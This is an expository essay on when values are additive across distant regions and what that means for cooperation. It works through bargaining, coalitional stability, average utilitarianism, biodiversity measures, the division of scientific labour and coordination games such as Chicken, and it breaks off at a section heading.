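If Alice and Bob spend only on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. Suppose instead that Alice gives 1 unit to Bob's goal and Bob gives 2 units to hers. Alice then gets 9 + 2 = 11, and Bob gets √2 + √6, or about 3.86. Bob loses only about 0.71 by spending 3 units on his own goal instead of 5, and he gains 1.41 from Alice's unit because it is the first that anyone has spent on his goal in her region.

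They could do better still. This exchange puts 4 units into Bob's goal, 1 in Alice's region and 3 in his own. If each put in 2 units instead, Alice would still get 11 and Bob would get 4. The uneven split is wasteful because Alice stops when Bob's marginal utility is 0.71 per unit, while Bob continues until it has fallen to 0.41. In effect, they are giving his utility different weights. Treutlein proves that when utilities are additive and the trade-offs open to each agent are smooth, the outcome can be Pareto-optimal only if everyone maximises the same weighted sum.

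Suppose that Alice and Bob both give Bob's utility twice the weight of Alice's. Each should then spend on Bob's goal until another unit of resources brings Bob only half a unit of utility, which happens at 2 units of spending. Alice can follow this rule without knowing how many resources Bob has.

Choosing the weights takes more knowledge. With equal weights, Alice and Bob would each spend only half a unit on Bob's goal, which would give Alice 14 and Bob 2, less than he gets on his own. Both gain only if Bob's weight is between about 1.6 and 2.2 times Alice's, and this range depends on how much each has to spend. Additivity lets them carry out a compromise separately, but they still have to choose the same fair one.

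Oesterheld thinks that rescaling all utility functions to have the same variance is promising. Treutlein objects that this can leave someone worse off than no compromise would. In his counterexample, the first player can give up 1 unit of utility to bring the second player 3, and the second player can do nothing more in return. Their utilities have the same variance, so the rescaled sum is highest when the first player makes the sacrifice.

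Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without an agreement. In the example, Alice and Bob would each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goal, giving Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.85. This allocation also maximises a weighted sum of their utilities in which Bob's weight is about 1.9 times Alice's.

Bob's utility function is additive even though he has diminishing returns, because they diminish separately in each region. It would not be additive if the returns diminished on the total that he and Alice spend on his goal, which is 15 − A − B. His utility would then be √(2(15 − A − B)). The first unit from Alice would be worth about 0.30 to him if he spent 5 units himself and about 0.38 if he spent 3, so she could no longer work out what her help was worth without predicting his choice. The original exchange would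 reduce his utility from 3.16 to 2.83. No exchange could benefit both of them, because anything that raised A + B for Alice would lower Bob's utility.

Which formula is right depends on why returns diminish. If the easy opportunities run out, as when miners exhaust the ore near the surface, each region has its own supply and returns diminish locally. But if Bob values each additional unit of something less when more of it already exists anywhere, only the total matters.

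### Reasons to join and reasons to leave

Even if Alice knows how to help Bob, she may have no reason to do it. Keeping all 10 units for her own goal is her dominant action, and Treutlein shows that it is still her best choice if she reasons evidentially but her choice isn't correlated with Bob's. He models evidential reasoning with dependency equilibria, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. A dependency equilibrium is a set of beliefs about everyone's actions under which each agent's action has the highest expected utility, given that she takes it. If those beliefs treat the agents' choices as independent, a dependency equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

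When choices are correlated, additivity makes the gains easy to calculate. Suppose that agents come in several types with different values, and that agents of the same type act alike. With n agents, the expected utility of an agent of type t is

what she produces for herself + (n − 1) × [sum over types s of p(s) × what an agent of type s produces for type t],

where p(s) is the probability she assigns to any given other agent being of type s.

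In one of Treutlein's examples, each agent has one of two equally likely types. A generous action produces 2 units of utility for each type, while a selfish action produces 3 for the agent's own type and nothing for the other. Suppose the agents' choices are perfectly correlated, so that everyone is generous or everyone is selfish. With one other agent, your expected utility is 2 + 2 = 4 if everyone is generous and 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5 if everyone is selfish. With ten others, it is 2 + 10 × 2 = 22 if everyone is generous and 3 + 10 × ½ × 3 = 18 if everyone is selfish. When there are many others, what you produce for yourself hardly matters compared with what they produce for you.

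Agents who would gain from cooperating with everyone might gain even more from cooperating with only some of the others. Treutlein calls a compromise coalitionally stable if no subgroup can secure more for all of its members by leaving. The Nash bargaining solution sometimes fails this test. In one of his examples, it gives two players 4.33 each and a third 5.67, although the third can do little for the other two. Those two could secure 5 each by cooperating only with each other.

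He proves that with additive utilities some stable compromise always exists, assuming that the members of any subgroup considering leaving expect the outsiders to respond with whichever of their Pareto-optimal strategies is worst for the subgroup. The outsiders may form any groups and pursue any efficient compromise within them, but they don't harm the leavers out of spite.

The guarantee can fail if outsiders instead go back to a Nash equilibrium in which each serves only its own values. Treutlein gives an example with three players, here called Carol, Dan and Erin. Carol and Dan each have three options, and Erin has only one worth considering.

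| Action | Utility for Carol | Utility for Dan | Utility for Erin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol serves her own goal | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Dan serves his own goal | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Carol or Dan serves a goal the two of them share | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Carol or Dan serves all three players | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Erin serves her own goal | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If all three players serve their own goals, Carol and Dan get 5 each and Erin gets 15, because she happens to benefit from what the other two do. If Carol and Dan both serve all three players, everyone is better off, with Carol and Dan getting 6 each and Erin getting 17. But Carol and Dan can get 8 each by leaving Erin out and working on their shared goal. This reduces Erin's utility to 5.

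Suppose outsiders always go back to pursuing their own goals. Erin can then count on 15 on her own, and Carol and Dan can count on 8 each as a pair. No combination of actions gives all three that much, so someone always has a reason to leave.

Under Treutlein's harsher assumption, Erin can count on only 5, because she has to expect Carol and Dan to team up. The outcome with 8, 8 and 5 is then stable, but it leaves Erin 10 units worse off than if nobody cooperated. Treutlein concludes that the Nash equilibrium may be the wrong baseline for measuring gains from cooperation, and suggests using what each agent could secure alone under the harsher assumption. It is unclear whether a stable compromise exists when some value systems are not additive.

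## Values that do not split: one proof, an average, biodiversity

An agent can care about how outcomes in two civilisations combine, even if the civilisations are physically separated and can't affect each other. Oesterheld names average utilitarianism, and possibly biodiversity, as ethical notions that depend on such combinations. He introduces the idea with a more whimsical example, an agent who wants a mathematical question settled.

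### At least one proof

The question is the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, with consequences for how the prime numbers are spread out. Oesterheld's agent wants at least one proof or disproof of it to exist somewhere in the multiverse, and she doesn't care about any further ones. Suppose two civilisations could each find a proof. Having no proof is worth 0 to her, one proof is worth 1 and two proofs are also worth 1, so

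I = 1 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −1.

The two lifeguards had the same interaction term, but for a physical reason, since nobody can rescue a man who is already out of the water. A second proof can exist alongside the first and may be more elegant, so it is worthless only because of what this agent wants.

Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026, and volunteers confirmed the proof by computer within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Oesterheld's agent now has the proof she wanted, so further proofs are worth nothing to her. Someone with the same kind of wish about an open question still has a utility function with the same structure.

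If there are many civilisations, you can't say what your effort is worth to her without guessing how likely the others are to find a proof. Your proof is worth 1 to her if nobody else finds one and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability that everyone else fails. With 100 others who each have an independent 1% chance, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 others, it is about 0.004%.

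The problem would disappear if she instead wanted as many civilisations as possible to find a proof for themselves. The values would then be 0, 1 and 2, and the interaction term would be zero. Most mathematicians probably want to know the answer themselves, or want the people around them to know it, and a proof in another galaxy would satisfy neither wish. Oesterheld's agent cares that somebody, anywhere, has found the truth. That preference is coherent, and perhaps some people have it about great discoveries, but it may well be rare.

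### Dividing the work of science

Because researchers can read each other's results, making the same discovery a second time often adds little. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) asked how a scientific community should therefore divide its researchers among rival methods.

In his main example, chemists want the structure of a "very important molecule". They can either study X-ray photographs or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any individual chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. But only model-building would have worked, so they never find the structure.

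If n of the N chemists use X-rays and the rest build models, the probability that the community succeeds is

p₁(n) + p₂(N − n) − Prob(both methods succeed),

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each method works with that many people. The last term is there because a second success is worth nothing. It is also the interaction term between the two groups of chemists, since the first group alone would be worth p₁ and the second alone p₂. If each group has an independent 50% chance, for example, then I = 0.75 + 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.25.

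Kitcher then simplifies the algebra by assuming that the two methods can't both succeed. This removes the interaction between the groups, so whatever reason remains for dividing the chemists comes from crowding within each group. In his first version, a method's chance of success is p(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ), where p is its chance with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. Each new person helps less than the one before. The best number to put on the more promising method is

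n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k,

as long as this is less than N. If it isn't, everyone should use the better method.

For 20 chemists, with p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.1, the formula gives 13.5. Of the two nearest whole numbers, 13 is very slightly better than 14.

| | Using X-rays | Building models | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the better method | 20 | 0 | 52% |
| Everyone competes for a prize | 18 | 2 | 56% |
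| Best division | 13 | 7 | 59% |

The middle row comes from Kitcher's suggestion that selfish scientists may serve the community better than high-minded ones. Suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to get it. A chemist's chance is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. When all 20 use X-rays, each has a 2.6% chance of the prize, and the first to switch to model-building gets a 2.9% chance. A second gains slightly by switching, but a third would lose, so 18 stay with X-rays and 2 build models. This division closes about half the gap. Kitcher finds that selfish choices can close much more of it if extra people quickly raise each method's chance of success and the methods are nearly equally promising.

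In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) uses a similar argument to explain why scientists give all the credit for a discovery to whoever made it first, however close the others were. He argues that this rule allocates researchers especially efficiently when successes after the first add little benefit to society.

Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass. His formula for these is p(3n²/M² − 2n³/M³), where M is the number of people at which the method reaches its full potential. If M is 10, the first person achieves 2.8% of that potential and the second adds 7.6%. The second person adds more because the first is already there, so early recruits are complements. Late recruits are substitutes, with the ninth adding 7.6% and the tenth 2.8%. A large community of prize-seekers can get stuck on one method, because anyone who switched alone would achieve almost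 nothing. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole team to another method.

In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move continents, but a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks this was better for geology, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

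These arrangements all depend on contact, because a prize-seeker has to know roughly how crowded each method is and someone has to award the prize. Civilisations that never hear from one another can't use them, though their proofs can be just as redundant.

The claim that repeated discoveries add little is also open to question. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that Kitcher's and Strevens's case relies on strong implicit assumptions about how replicable findings are, and that the priority rule discourages people from repeating one another's work. A computer-checked proof is close to ideal for Kitcher and Strevens because a second proof hardly makes the theorem more certain, whereas repeating an experiment can make its result considerably more certain.

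The value of repeating a study depends on how plausible the hypothesis was to begin with. Suppose a positive result is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, and someone values the hypothesis in proportion to how confident scientists can be in it. If scientists start at 50%, one positive result takes them to 80% and two independent ones to about 94%. The interaction term is 94 + 50 − 80 − 80 = −16 percentage points, so the studies are substitutes, though the second still adds about 14 points. If scientists start at 10%, the figures are about 31% and 64%, and the interaction term is 64 + 10 − 31 − 31 = +12, so the second study adds more than the first.

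### An average over everyone

To see how average utilitarianism fails to be additive, suppose two distant regions each hold 10 people at welfare 4, and each region may add 10 people at welfare 8. If neither does, the average is 4. If one does, it is 160/30, or about 5.33. If both do, it is 240/40 = 6. So

I = 6 + 4 − 160/30 − 160/30 ≈ −0.67.

The first group of new people raises the average by 1.33 and the second by only 0.67, although the two groups have equally good lives and neither affects the other.

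For an average utilitarian, a distant region's choice can make an act harmful, not just less valuable. Suppose the first region could instead add 10 people at welfare 5. If the second region adds nobody, this raises the average from 4 to 4.33. If the second region adds its 10 people at welfare 8, the same act lowers the average from 5.33 to 5.25. Someone trying to help an average utilitarian can therefore do harm by that person's own standard, while someone trying to help the agent who wants a proof can at worst waste her time.

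The general rule is that adding m people at welfare w to a world of N people with average welfare A changes the average by

m(w − A) / (N + m).

The average welfare elsewhere determines whether new people raise or lower the overall average, and the number of people elsewhere determines by how much. If the new people are below average, the interaction term I can be positive. Suppose two regions each have 10 people at welfare 8 and can each add 10 more at welfare 4. The first addition lowers the overall average from 8 to 6.67, and the second lowers it only to 6, so I is about +0.67.

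None of this arises if the size of the population is fixed, because the average is then the total divided by a constant and is as additive as the total. If each region of 10 can raise its own people from 4 to 6, the average is 4 if neither does, 5 if one does and 6 if both do, so the interaction term I is zero. The average stops being additive once anyone can change the size of the population. Suppose the first region can still raise its people to 6, while the second can add 10 people at welfare 8. The first change alone gives an average of 5, the second alone gives 5.33, and both together give 6, so I is about −0.33. The first region's improvement raises the average by less when the second region adds people, because the same gain is divided among 30 people instead of 20.

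*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) gives an example in which total and average utilitarians can choose differently. Ten billion people have welfare 1. We can raise them all to 2, or leave them as they are and create n new people at welfare 1.5. Total utilitarians prefer to create the new people once n exceeds about 6.7 billion. Average utilitarians never do, because creating them leaves the average below 1.5 for any n, while raising everyone's welfare brings it to 2.

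Some people are only partly averagist, a possibility Oesterheld also mentions. Suppose someone's utility is half the total welfare plus half the average. The total adds nothing to the interaction term, so in the example with regions at welfare 4 the term is half of −0.67, or about −0.33. Her values are still not additive, but the total changes by 80 whenever a region adds its 10 people, which is far more than the interaction term. If she is close to what Oesterheld means by "mostly" additive, a helper who ignored the other region would seldom choose wrongly.

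Concern for equality can also make the value of improving one region depend on what happens in a distant one, even with fixed populations. Suppose someone values average welfare minus half the gap between the two regions' averages, and each region can raise its 10 people from 4 to 6. The outcome is worth 4 to her if neither does, 5 − 1 = 4 if only one does, because the new inequality cancels the gain in average welfare, and 6 if both do. The interaction term is +2, since each region's improvement is worth nothing to her without the other's. This is so even though neither population will ever know that the other exists.

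### The Egyptians again

Derek Parfit stated the Egyptian objection in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), writing that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether to have a child. If average utilitarianism is right, an archaeological discovery that ancient Egyptians lived much better than anyone thought could, in principle, turn a good decision to have a child into a bad one.

An average utilitarian can reply that the objection begs the question, because she ranks whole histories of the world, Egyptians included, and never proposed to measure how good it is to add a child. Harsanyi offered a reason for ranking histories by their average welfare. If you had to choose between two histories without knowing who you would be, with an equal chance of being anyone in them, your expected welfare in each would be its average welfare. The Egyptians would matter to your choice because you might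 be one of them.

The reply is less convincing when the choice affects how many people there are. Harsanyi's lottery guarantees you a place in whichever history you choose. It treats additional people as changing only your odds of occupying each position, although the choice also determines whether those people exist. If the lottery instead drew your identity from a fixed set of possible people, some of whom are never born, a larger population would give you a better chance of existing. If you counted non-existence as zero, you would then rank histories by total welfare.

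Her better reply is that it isn't always absurd to care what ancient people did. If you are about to spend ten years trying to prove a theorem, it matters a great deal whether a Greek mathematician already proved it, so research in the history of mathematics is relevant to your decision. The objection therefore has to be about welfare in particular, since distant or long-dead people can affect the value of other things we do. A second proof may be of no use to anyone, but a second happy person enjoys her life just as much as the first, and it is hard to see how the Egyptians could take anything away from that.

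The disagreement seems to be about whether a life is good only because it is good for the person living it. If so, separate terms for distant people are very natural. Average utilitarians have to say that the quality of the whole also matters, as it does in an exhibition, where adding a decent picture can make the whole worse.

She could try to avoid the problem by averaging over fewer people. Leaving out the dead would exclude the Egyptians, but not civilisations that are alive now and out of reach. She could instead average within each region and add up the averages, which would make her values additive across regions. In the first example, each region that adds its 10 people raises its own average from 4 to 6, so the sum is 8, 10 or 12 and the interaction term is zero. But a region of ten people would then count as much as a region of ten billion, which few average utilitarians would accept.

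Another response is to keep average utilitarianism and argue that its odd implications rarely matter. Tarsney and Thomas prove that average utilitarians rank options as critical-level utilitarians do when the unaffected population is large enough. But the critical level is the average welfare of that unaffected population, so the ranking still depends on how well off unaffected people are, which was Parfit's complaint.

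### Counting species

The simplest measure of biodiversity is the number of species that exist. Suppose one site has species a, b and c, and another has c and d. Protecting the first site alone saves 3 species, protecting the second alone saves 2, and protecting both saves 4. If every species dies out wherever it has no protection, the interaction term is

I = 4 + 0 − 3 − 2 = −1.

The missing unit is species c, which each site would have saved without the other. If the sites shared two species, I would equal −2, and if they shared none, it would equal 0. Someone who valued each population separately would count c at both sites, for a total of 5, and so would have additive values.

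Each species here works like the Riemann hypothesis. The conservationist wants at least one population of it somewhere, and further populations add nothing. (This leaves out the practical reason for wanting several, which is that any one of them might die out.)

If life evolved independently on two planets, they probably have no species in common. The number of species in the universe is then the sum of the numbers on each planet, so someone who wants as many species as possible has additive values. Biodiversity is a problem for cooperation between distant agents only if life on one planet can duplicate life on another in some broader sense than sharing species. That may be why Oesterheld says only that biodiversity "potentially" fails to decompose.

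Economists who study diversity have ways of expressing that broader sense. Most people would say that a beetle, a slightly different beetle and a lizard make a less diverse collection than a beetle, a lizard and an oak, though both collections have three species. Martin Weitzman's *On Diversity* (1992) starts from the distances between species, which might reflect how much their genes differ. The distance from a species to a set is its distance to the nearest member. The diversity of a set S is then

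The value of a set of species S, written V(S), is the largest sum, over all species i in S, of V(S without i) and the distance from i to the rest of S.

This defines the diversity of a set in terms of smaller sets, down to single species, which all get the same value. Suppose that value is zero, and the two beetles are at distance 1 from each other and distance 10 from the lizard. The beetles together then have a diversity of 1, and either beetle with the lizard has a diversity of 10. The diversity of all three is 11, whichever species is removed first. Removing a beetle leaves a pair with a diversity of 10, and adding the beetle back contributes 1. Removing the lizard leaves a pair with a diversity of 1, and adding the lizard back contributes 10.

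Now suppose that the lizard is safe and two agents can each save one of the beetles. Diversity is 0 if neither acts, 10 if one does and 11 if both do, so

I = 11 + 0 − 10 − 10 = −9.

The interaction term would be 3 + 1 − 2 − 2 = 0 if value were a simple count of species. The agents save different species, but on Weitzman's measure the second beetle adds very little to the first, because either agent acting alone preserves almost a whole branch of life.

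Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe explain such overlaps in terms of features. In *A Theory of Diversity* (2002), they give each feature F a weight λ_F, and the diversity of a set of species is

D(S) = the sum of λ_F over all features F that at least one species in S has.

A feature could be having wings, being a mammal or being a particular species. Each feature counts once, however many species have it. In the beetle example, we could give a total weight of 9 to the features both beetles share, 1 to those unique to each beetle, and 10 to those of the lizard. Saving one beetle then adds 9 + 1 = 10 and saving the other as well adds 1, the same values as on Weitzman's measure.

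In this theory, diversity is a sum over features rather than over species or sites. The interaction term between two sites is minus the total weight of the features that both would preserve and nothing else would. If no weight is negative, this term is zero or negative, so the sites are either independent or substitutes. The site example is the special case where each species is its own feature with weight 1, and the value of a proof is the case with only one feature.

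Someone with such values would have reason to treat distant planets as partly redundant, because planets with no species in common could still both have flying animals, plants that live on light, or creatures that sing. If she gives weight to these shared features, a second planet of singing animals adds less than the first, but it adds just as much if she gives weight only to species. The theory doesn't specify which features to count, and how far her values are from additive depends mostly on that choice.

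On a single planet, habitats can also be complements. A migratory bird may need one country's marshes for breeding and another's for the winter. Protecting either place alone does nothing for the bird, so the interaction term is +1. This dependence is physical, like that of the two farmers on the river, so it can't arise between planets if nothing travels between them.

### What countries save by planning together

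If conservation on Earth involves so much overlap, countries that plan together should be able to protect the same species for less money. In *Between-country collaboration and consideration of costs increase conservation planning efficiency in the Mediterranean Basin* (2009), Salit Kark and colleagues compared plans in which Mediterranean countries coordinated fully, partly or not at all. They estimated that full coordination would cut the cost of protecting the region's vertebrates by nearly half.

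Overlap accounts for only part of the saving. Suppose that country A has species a, b and c, country B has c and d, and protecting a species costs 2 in either country. Planning separately, they spend 6 + 4 = 10. Planning together, they protect c only once and spend 8. In this example, the saving comes entirely from the interaction between their sites.

But if protecting c costs 6 in A and 2 in B, separate plans cost 14 and the joint plan still costs 8. The overlap is the same as before, but the saving has tripled because the joint plan protects c in B, where it's cheaper.

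Differences in cost can produce a large saving even when there is no interaction. Suppose two countries each want to protect 10 hectares of forest, values are additive, and every hectare is worth the same wherever it is. If a hectare costs 6 in one country and 2 in the other, separate plans cost 80. Buying all 20 hectares in the cheaper country costs 40, half as much. Land prices vary enormously around the Mediterranean, and the study's title mentions costs as prominently as collaboration.

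The saving also depends on the targets. If each country has to meet a target for every species inside its borders, separate plans will necessarily duplicate a lot of work, and the saving from joint planning would be smaller with looser national targets. Negotiating and running a joint programme also costs money. To isolate the interaction, you would have to give every country the same costs and see how much of the saving was left.

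The distinction matters for agents who can't communicate. If a value is additive, they can capture savings like those in the forest example on their own, provided they know roughly what things cost elsewhere. The country with expensive land could spend its money on something else that both countries want, and neither has to know what the other has already protected. But only one country should protect species c, and they can't get this right separately unless they have some way of knowing which one it is.

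### Moore's organic unities

The philosopher G. E. Moore thought that non-additive values were common. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he warned against assuming that a whole is worth the sum of its parts. He called wholes whose value differs from that sum organic unities. For example, he thought that a beautiful object nobody sees has little value, and so does awareness by itself, but someone's awareness of a beautiful object can be very valuable.

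With made-up numbers, the object might be worth 1 by itself, bare awareness 1, and the two together 10. The interaction term is then 10 + 0 − 1 − 1 = +8. Moore distinguished the value of something "on the whole", here 10, from its value "as a whole", which is what remains after subtracting the values of the parts, here 8. When having neither part is worth nothing, the value as a whole equals the interaction term.

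He also insisted that the parts don't become more valuable by belonging to a good whole. The painting is still worth 1 when someone looks at it, and the extra 8 belongs to the combination. Where we assign the extra 8 doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to hang the painting, because she will produce 9 units of value if there is a viewer and 1 if there isn't.

Moore's principle shows that values needn't be additive, but not that they fail to be additive across the universe. In his example the parts have to be in contact, since a person can't see a painting in a galaxy whose light never arrives. Organic unities of that sort, like orchestras, lie within a single region, so values remain additive across regions. Additivity across regions fails only if value depends on a whole whose parts never meet, such as an average, a gap between two populations or a catalogue of all living forms. Moore's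 examples don't settle whether such a whole can be worth caring about when nobody will ever be able to see it.

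## How this differs from Bach or Stravinsky and Chicken

The best-known games with non-additive utility involve people who meet, whereas an agent who wants a single proof to exist cares how the actions of people who never meet combine. Oesterheld mentions two of these games, Bach or Stravinsky and Chicken, to illustrate why additivity would be a poor assumption on Earth. Both have non-zero interaction terms, as the wish for one proof does, but game theorists usually classify the games by their equilibria.

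### Coordination as a choice between equilibria

The usual view of coordination comes from the economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher David Lewis. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling treated coordination as a problem of matching expectations. Each person tries to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too. According to the Nobel Prize committee (2005), Schelling turned attention away from games of pure conflict, such as chess, because almost all decisions involving several people mix conflicting and common interests.

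Schönherr (2021), in *Salience reasoning in coordination games*, gives an example without conflict. Two friends want to have lunch together at McDonald's or Wendy's and don't care which. If eating together is worth 1 to each of them and missing each other is worth 0, the interaction term is 1 + 1 − 0 − 0 = +2. Both going to McDonald's and both going to Wendy's are strict Nash equilibria, meaning that either friend would be worse off if she alone switched. Schönherr defines pure coordination games as those with several strict equilibria in which one player's gain doesn't require the other's sacrifice.

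In *Convention* (1969), Lewis used a more demanding notion than Nash equilibrium. A combination of actions is a coordination equilibrium if nobody would have been better off had any one person, herself or someone else, acted differently. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a Nash equilibrium but not a coordination equilibrium, because each player would have been better off if the other had cooperated. For Lewis, a coordination problem has at least two strict coordination equilibria, and "coincidence of interest predominates".

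### The two classic games

In Bach or Stravinsky, two friends want to go to a concert together, but Bea prefers Bach and Stan prefers Stravinsky.

| | Stan goes to Bach | Stan goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bea goes to Bach | Bea 2, Stan 1 | Bea 0, Stan 0 |
| Bea goes to Stravinsky | Bea 0, Stan 0 | Bea 1, Stan 2 |

The interaction term is 2 + 1 − 0 − 0 = +3 for Bea and 1 + 2 − 0 − 0 = +3 for Stan. Meeting at either concert is both a strict equilibrium and a coordination equilibrium, because if either of them switched, both would get nothing. Whether their interests coincide enough for Lewis is a matter of judgement, because Bea loses as much by joining Stan at his favourite concert instead of meeting him at hers as she would then lose by sitting there alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* uses this game to illustrate what it calls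 a mixed-motive coordination problem, in which two agents must choose the same one of several Pareto-optimal solutions to get an acceptable outcome.

In a third equilibrium, each friend goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. Bea then expects 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 from Bach and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 from Stravinsky, so she has no reason to change her probabilities, and the same is true for Stan. But they meet only 4/9 of the time, and each expects less than the 1 they would get from meeting at the concert they like less.

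In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight on.

| | The other driver swerves | The other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | You get 3 | You get 1 |
| You go straight | You get 4 | You get 0 |

The interaction term is 3 + 0 − 1 − 4 = −2. There are again two strict equilibria, but in each of them one driver swerves and the other goes straight, because each driver does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. Each driver wants to be the one who goes straight. In a third equilibrium, each swerves half the time, which gives both an expected payoff of 2 and a one in four chance of a crash.

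Neither of Chicken's strict equilibria passes Lewis's test for a coordination equilibrium, because a driver who swerves alone gets 1 but would have got 3 if the other had swerved too. Many game theorists call Chicken an anti-coordination game, but the players still face Schelling's problem, since neither knows what to do without guessing what the other will do.

### Why an additive game can't work this way

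When every player's utility function is additive, player i's action affects her utility only through her local term uᵢᵢ, so her best action doesn't depend on what the others do.

Suppose such a game had two different strict equilibria. At least one player, i, would choose differently in the two, say a in the first and b in the second. She would lose by switching from a to b in the first, so uᵢᵢ(a) > uᵢᵢ(b). She would also lose by switching from b to a in the second, so uᵢᵢ(b) > uᵢᵢ(a). These can't both be true, so an additive game has at most one strict equilibrium.

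Bach or Stravinsky and Chicken each have two strict Nash equilibria, and each player acts differently in the two. A player with an additive utility function would have the same best action whatever the other player did, so none of the four utility functions in these games is additive.

When payoffs are additive, each player has a separate optimisation problem, and an equilibrium is a list of the players' solutions. *Remarks on Nash equilibria for games with additively coupled payoffs* (Balder, 1995) uses this fact to prove that equilibria exist in some much more complicated games.

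An additive game can have several equilibria if a player has two actions tied for best. But any combination of best actions is then an equilibrium, so players who aim at different equilibria still end up in one. In the two friends' game, by contrast, if one aims at the McDonald's equilibrium and the other at the Wendy's equilibrium, both eat alone.

The converse of the theorem is false, because a game can have non-additive utility and only one equilibrium. Hofstadter's $5 dilemma is an example, since defecting is dominant.

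Root and Sadler call two utility functions strategically equivalent if, for any given actions by the opponents, both rank the player's own actions in the same order. A player in Hofstadter's game prefers defecting whatever the other player does, and so does a player in the additive version where a lone defector gets $4. Their utility functions are therefore strategically equivalent, although only the second is additive. Bea, by contrast, prefers Bach if Stan is at Bach and Stravinsky if he is at Stravinsky. An additive utility function would rank her two actions the same way in both cases, so no additive function is strategically equivalent to hers.

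With two players and two actions, an interaction term changes your best action only if it is large enough to turn a gain from acting into a loss, or the reverse. In Hofstadter's game, the interaction term only increases the loss from cooperating. In Chicken, swerving gains you 1 if the other driver goes straight and loses you 1 if she swerves, so your best action depends on hers.

### Crashes, proofs and who pays

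In Chicken and Bach or Stravinsky, the players' choices affect each other only when the players can meet. Two drivers on separate roads would have no reason to swerve, and Bea and Stan enjoy each other's company only if they are in the same hall. But when the goal is to have one proof, a second proof is redundant no matter how far it is from the first.

The payoffs don't show which kind of dependence is present. Two civilisations that will never make contact might each want both of them to build the same kind of monument, though one prefers pyramids and the other prefers spheres. Their payoffs could be exactly those of Bea and Stan, even though nothing either civilisation builds affects the other.

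The source of the dependence matters in practice because physical dependence usually comes with some form of contact. Bea can phone Stan, and each driver can watch the other's car. Two agents who depend on each other only through someone's values may have the same need to predict each other but no way to find out anything about each other.

In the classic games, the players also disagree about which equilibrium is better. This disagreement is separate from the source of the dependence. In Oesterheld's example, two drivers meet on a road and can each keep right or left. Both get 0 if they choose the same side and −10 if they don't. The interaction term is 0 + 0 + 10 + 10 = +20, and the dependence is as physical as in Chicken, but the drivers don't disagree because both equilibria give them 0.

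Two people who want the same proof may or may not be in conflict, depending on whose effort each of them counts. Suppose two mathematicians who are out of contact each want at least one proof to exist, which is worth 1 to each of them. Either can find a proof for certain, but the effort has a disutility of c, where c is between 0 and 1. If each counts only her own effort, the payoffs are as follows.

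| | The other works | The other doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| You work | 1 − c | 1 − c |
| You don't work | 1 | 0 |

The interaction term is (1 − c) + 0 − (1 − c) − 1 = −1. The game has two strict equilibria. Exactly one mathematician works in each, and both mathematicians prefer the equilibrium in which the other works. This is a volunteer's dilemma, a game in which one costly contribution secures a benefit for everyone and further contributions add nothing.

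The proof game resembles Chicken, with working corresponding to swerving. Each player hopes the other will do it, and the worst outcome follows if neither does. But a driver who swerves wishes the other had swerved too, whereas a mathematician who works gets 1 − c whatever the other does. The proof game's equilibria therefore pass Lewis's test, unlike those of Chicken.

Now suppose that both mathematicians count the total cost, whoever bears it. Their payoffs are then identical:

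- neither works: 0
- exactly one works: 1 − c
- both work: 1 − 2c

If c is 0.2, for example, these are 0, 0.8 and 0.6. The interaction term is (1 − 2c) + 0 − (1 − c) − (1 − c) = −1, the same as before, and there are still two strict equilibria. But neither mathematician cares which of them does the work, so they can disagree only about what each of them is about to do.

Counting the total cost lowers your utility by c whenever the other mathematician works. Nothing you do can change that, so it doesn't affect your best action. Root and Sadler point out that a utility function stays strategically equivalent when you add any amount that depends only on what the opponents do. In both versions of the proof game, your best action is to work if the other mathematician rests and to rest if she works.

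The same change removes the conflict from Chicken. Suppose each driver gets an extra 3 whenever the other goes straight. Both drivers then get 4 if exactly one of them swerves and 3 otherwise. Their interests are now identical, but each still gains or loses exactly as much as before by changing her own action. So the value of one player's action can depend on the other's in the same way whether or not their interests conflict.

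Oesterheld's cooperators are like the mathematicians who count total cost, because they all maximise the same compromise utility function. They may disagree about its weights, but once they settle those, they only have to decide who does what.

Agents with the same goal can end up with an outcome that none of them can improve alone, even though a better one is available. Suppose that either of two mathematicians can find a proof worth 1, and that working on it lowers their shared utility by 0.1 if the first does it and by 0.3 if the second does. The best outcome, worth 0.9, is for the first to work alone. If the second works alone instead, the outcome is worth 0.7. The first would reduce this to 0.6 by joining in, and the second would reduce it to 0 by stopping, so neither can improve the outcome by changing only her own action, although both would prefer to swap.

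### Whiff and Poof

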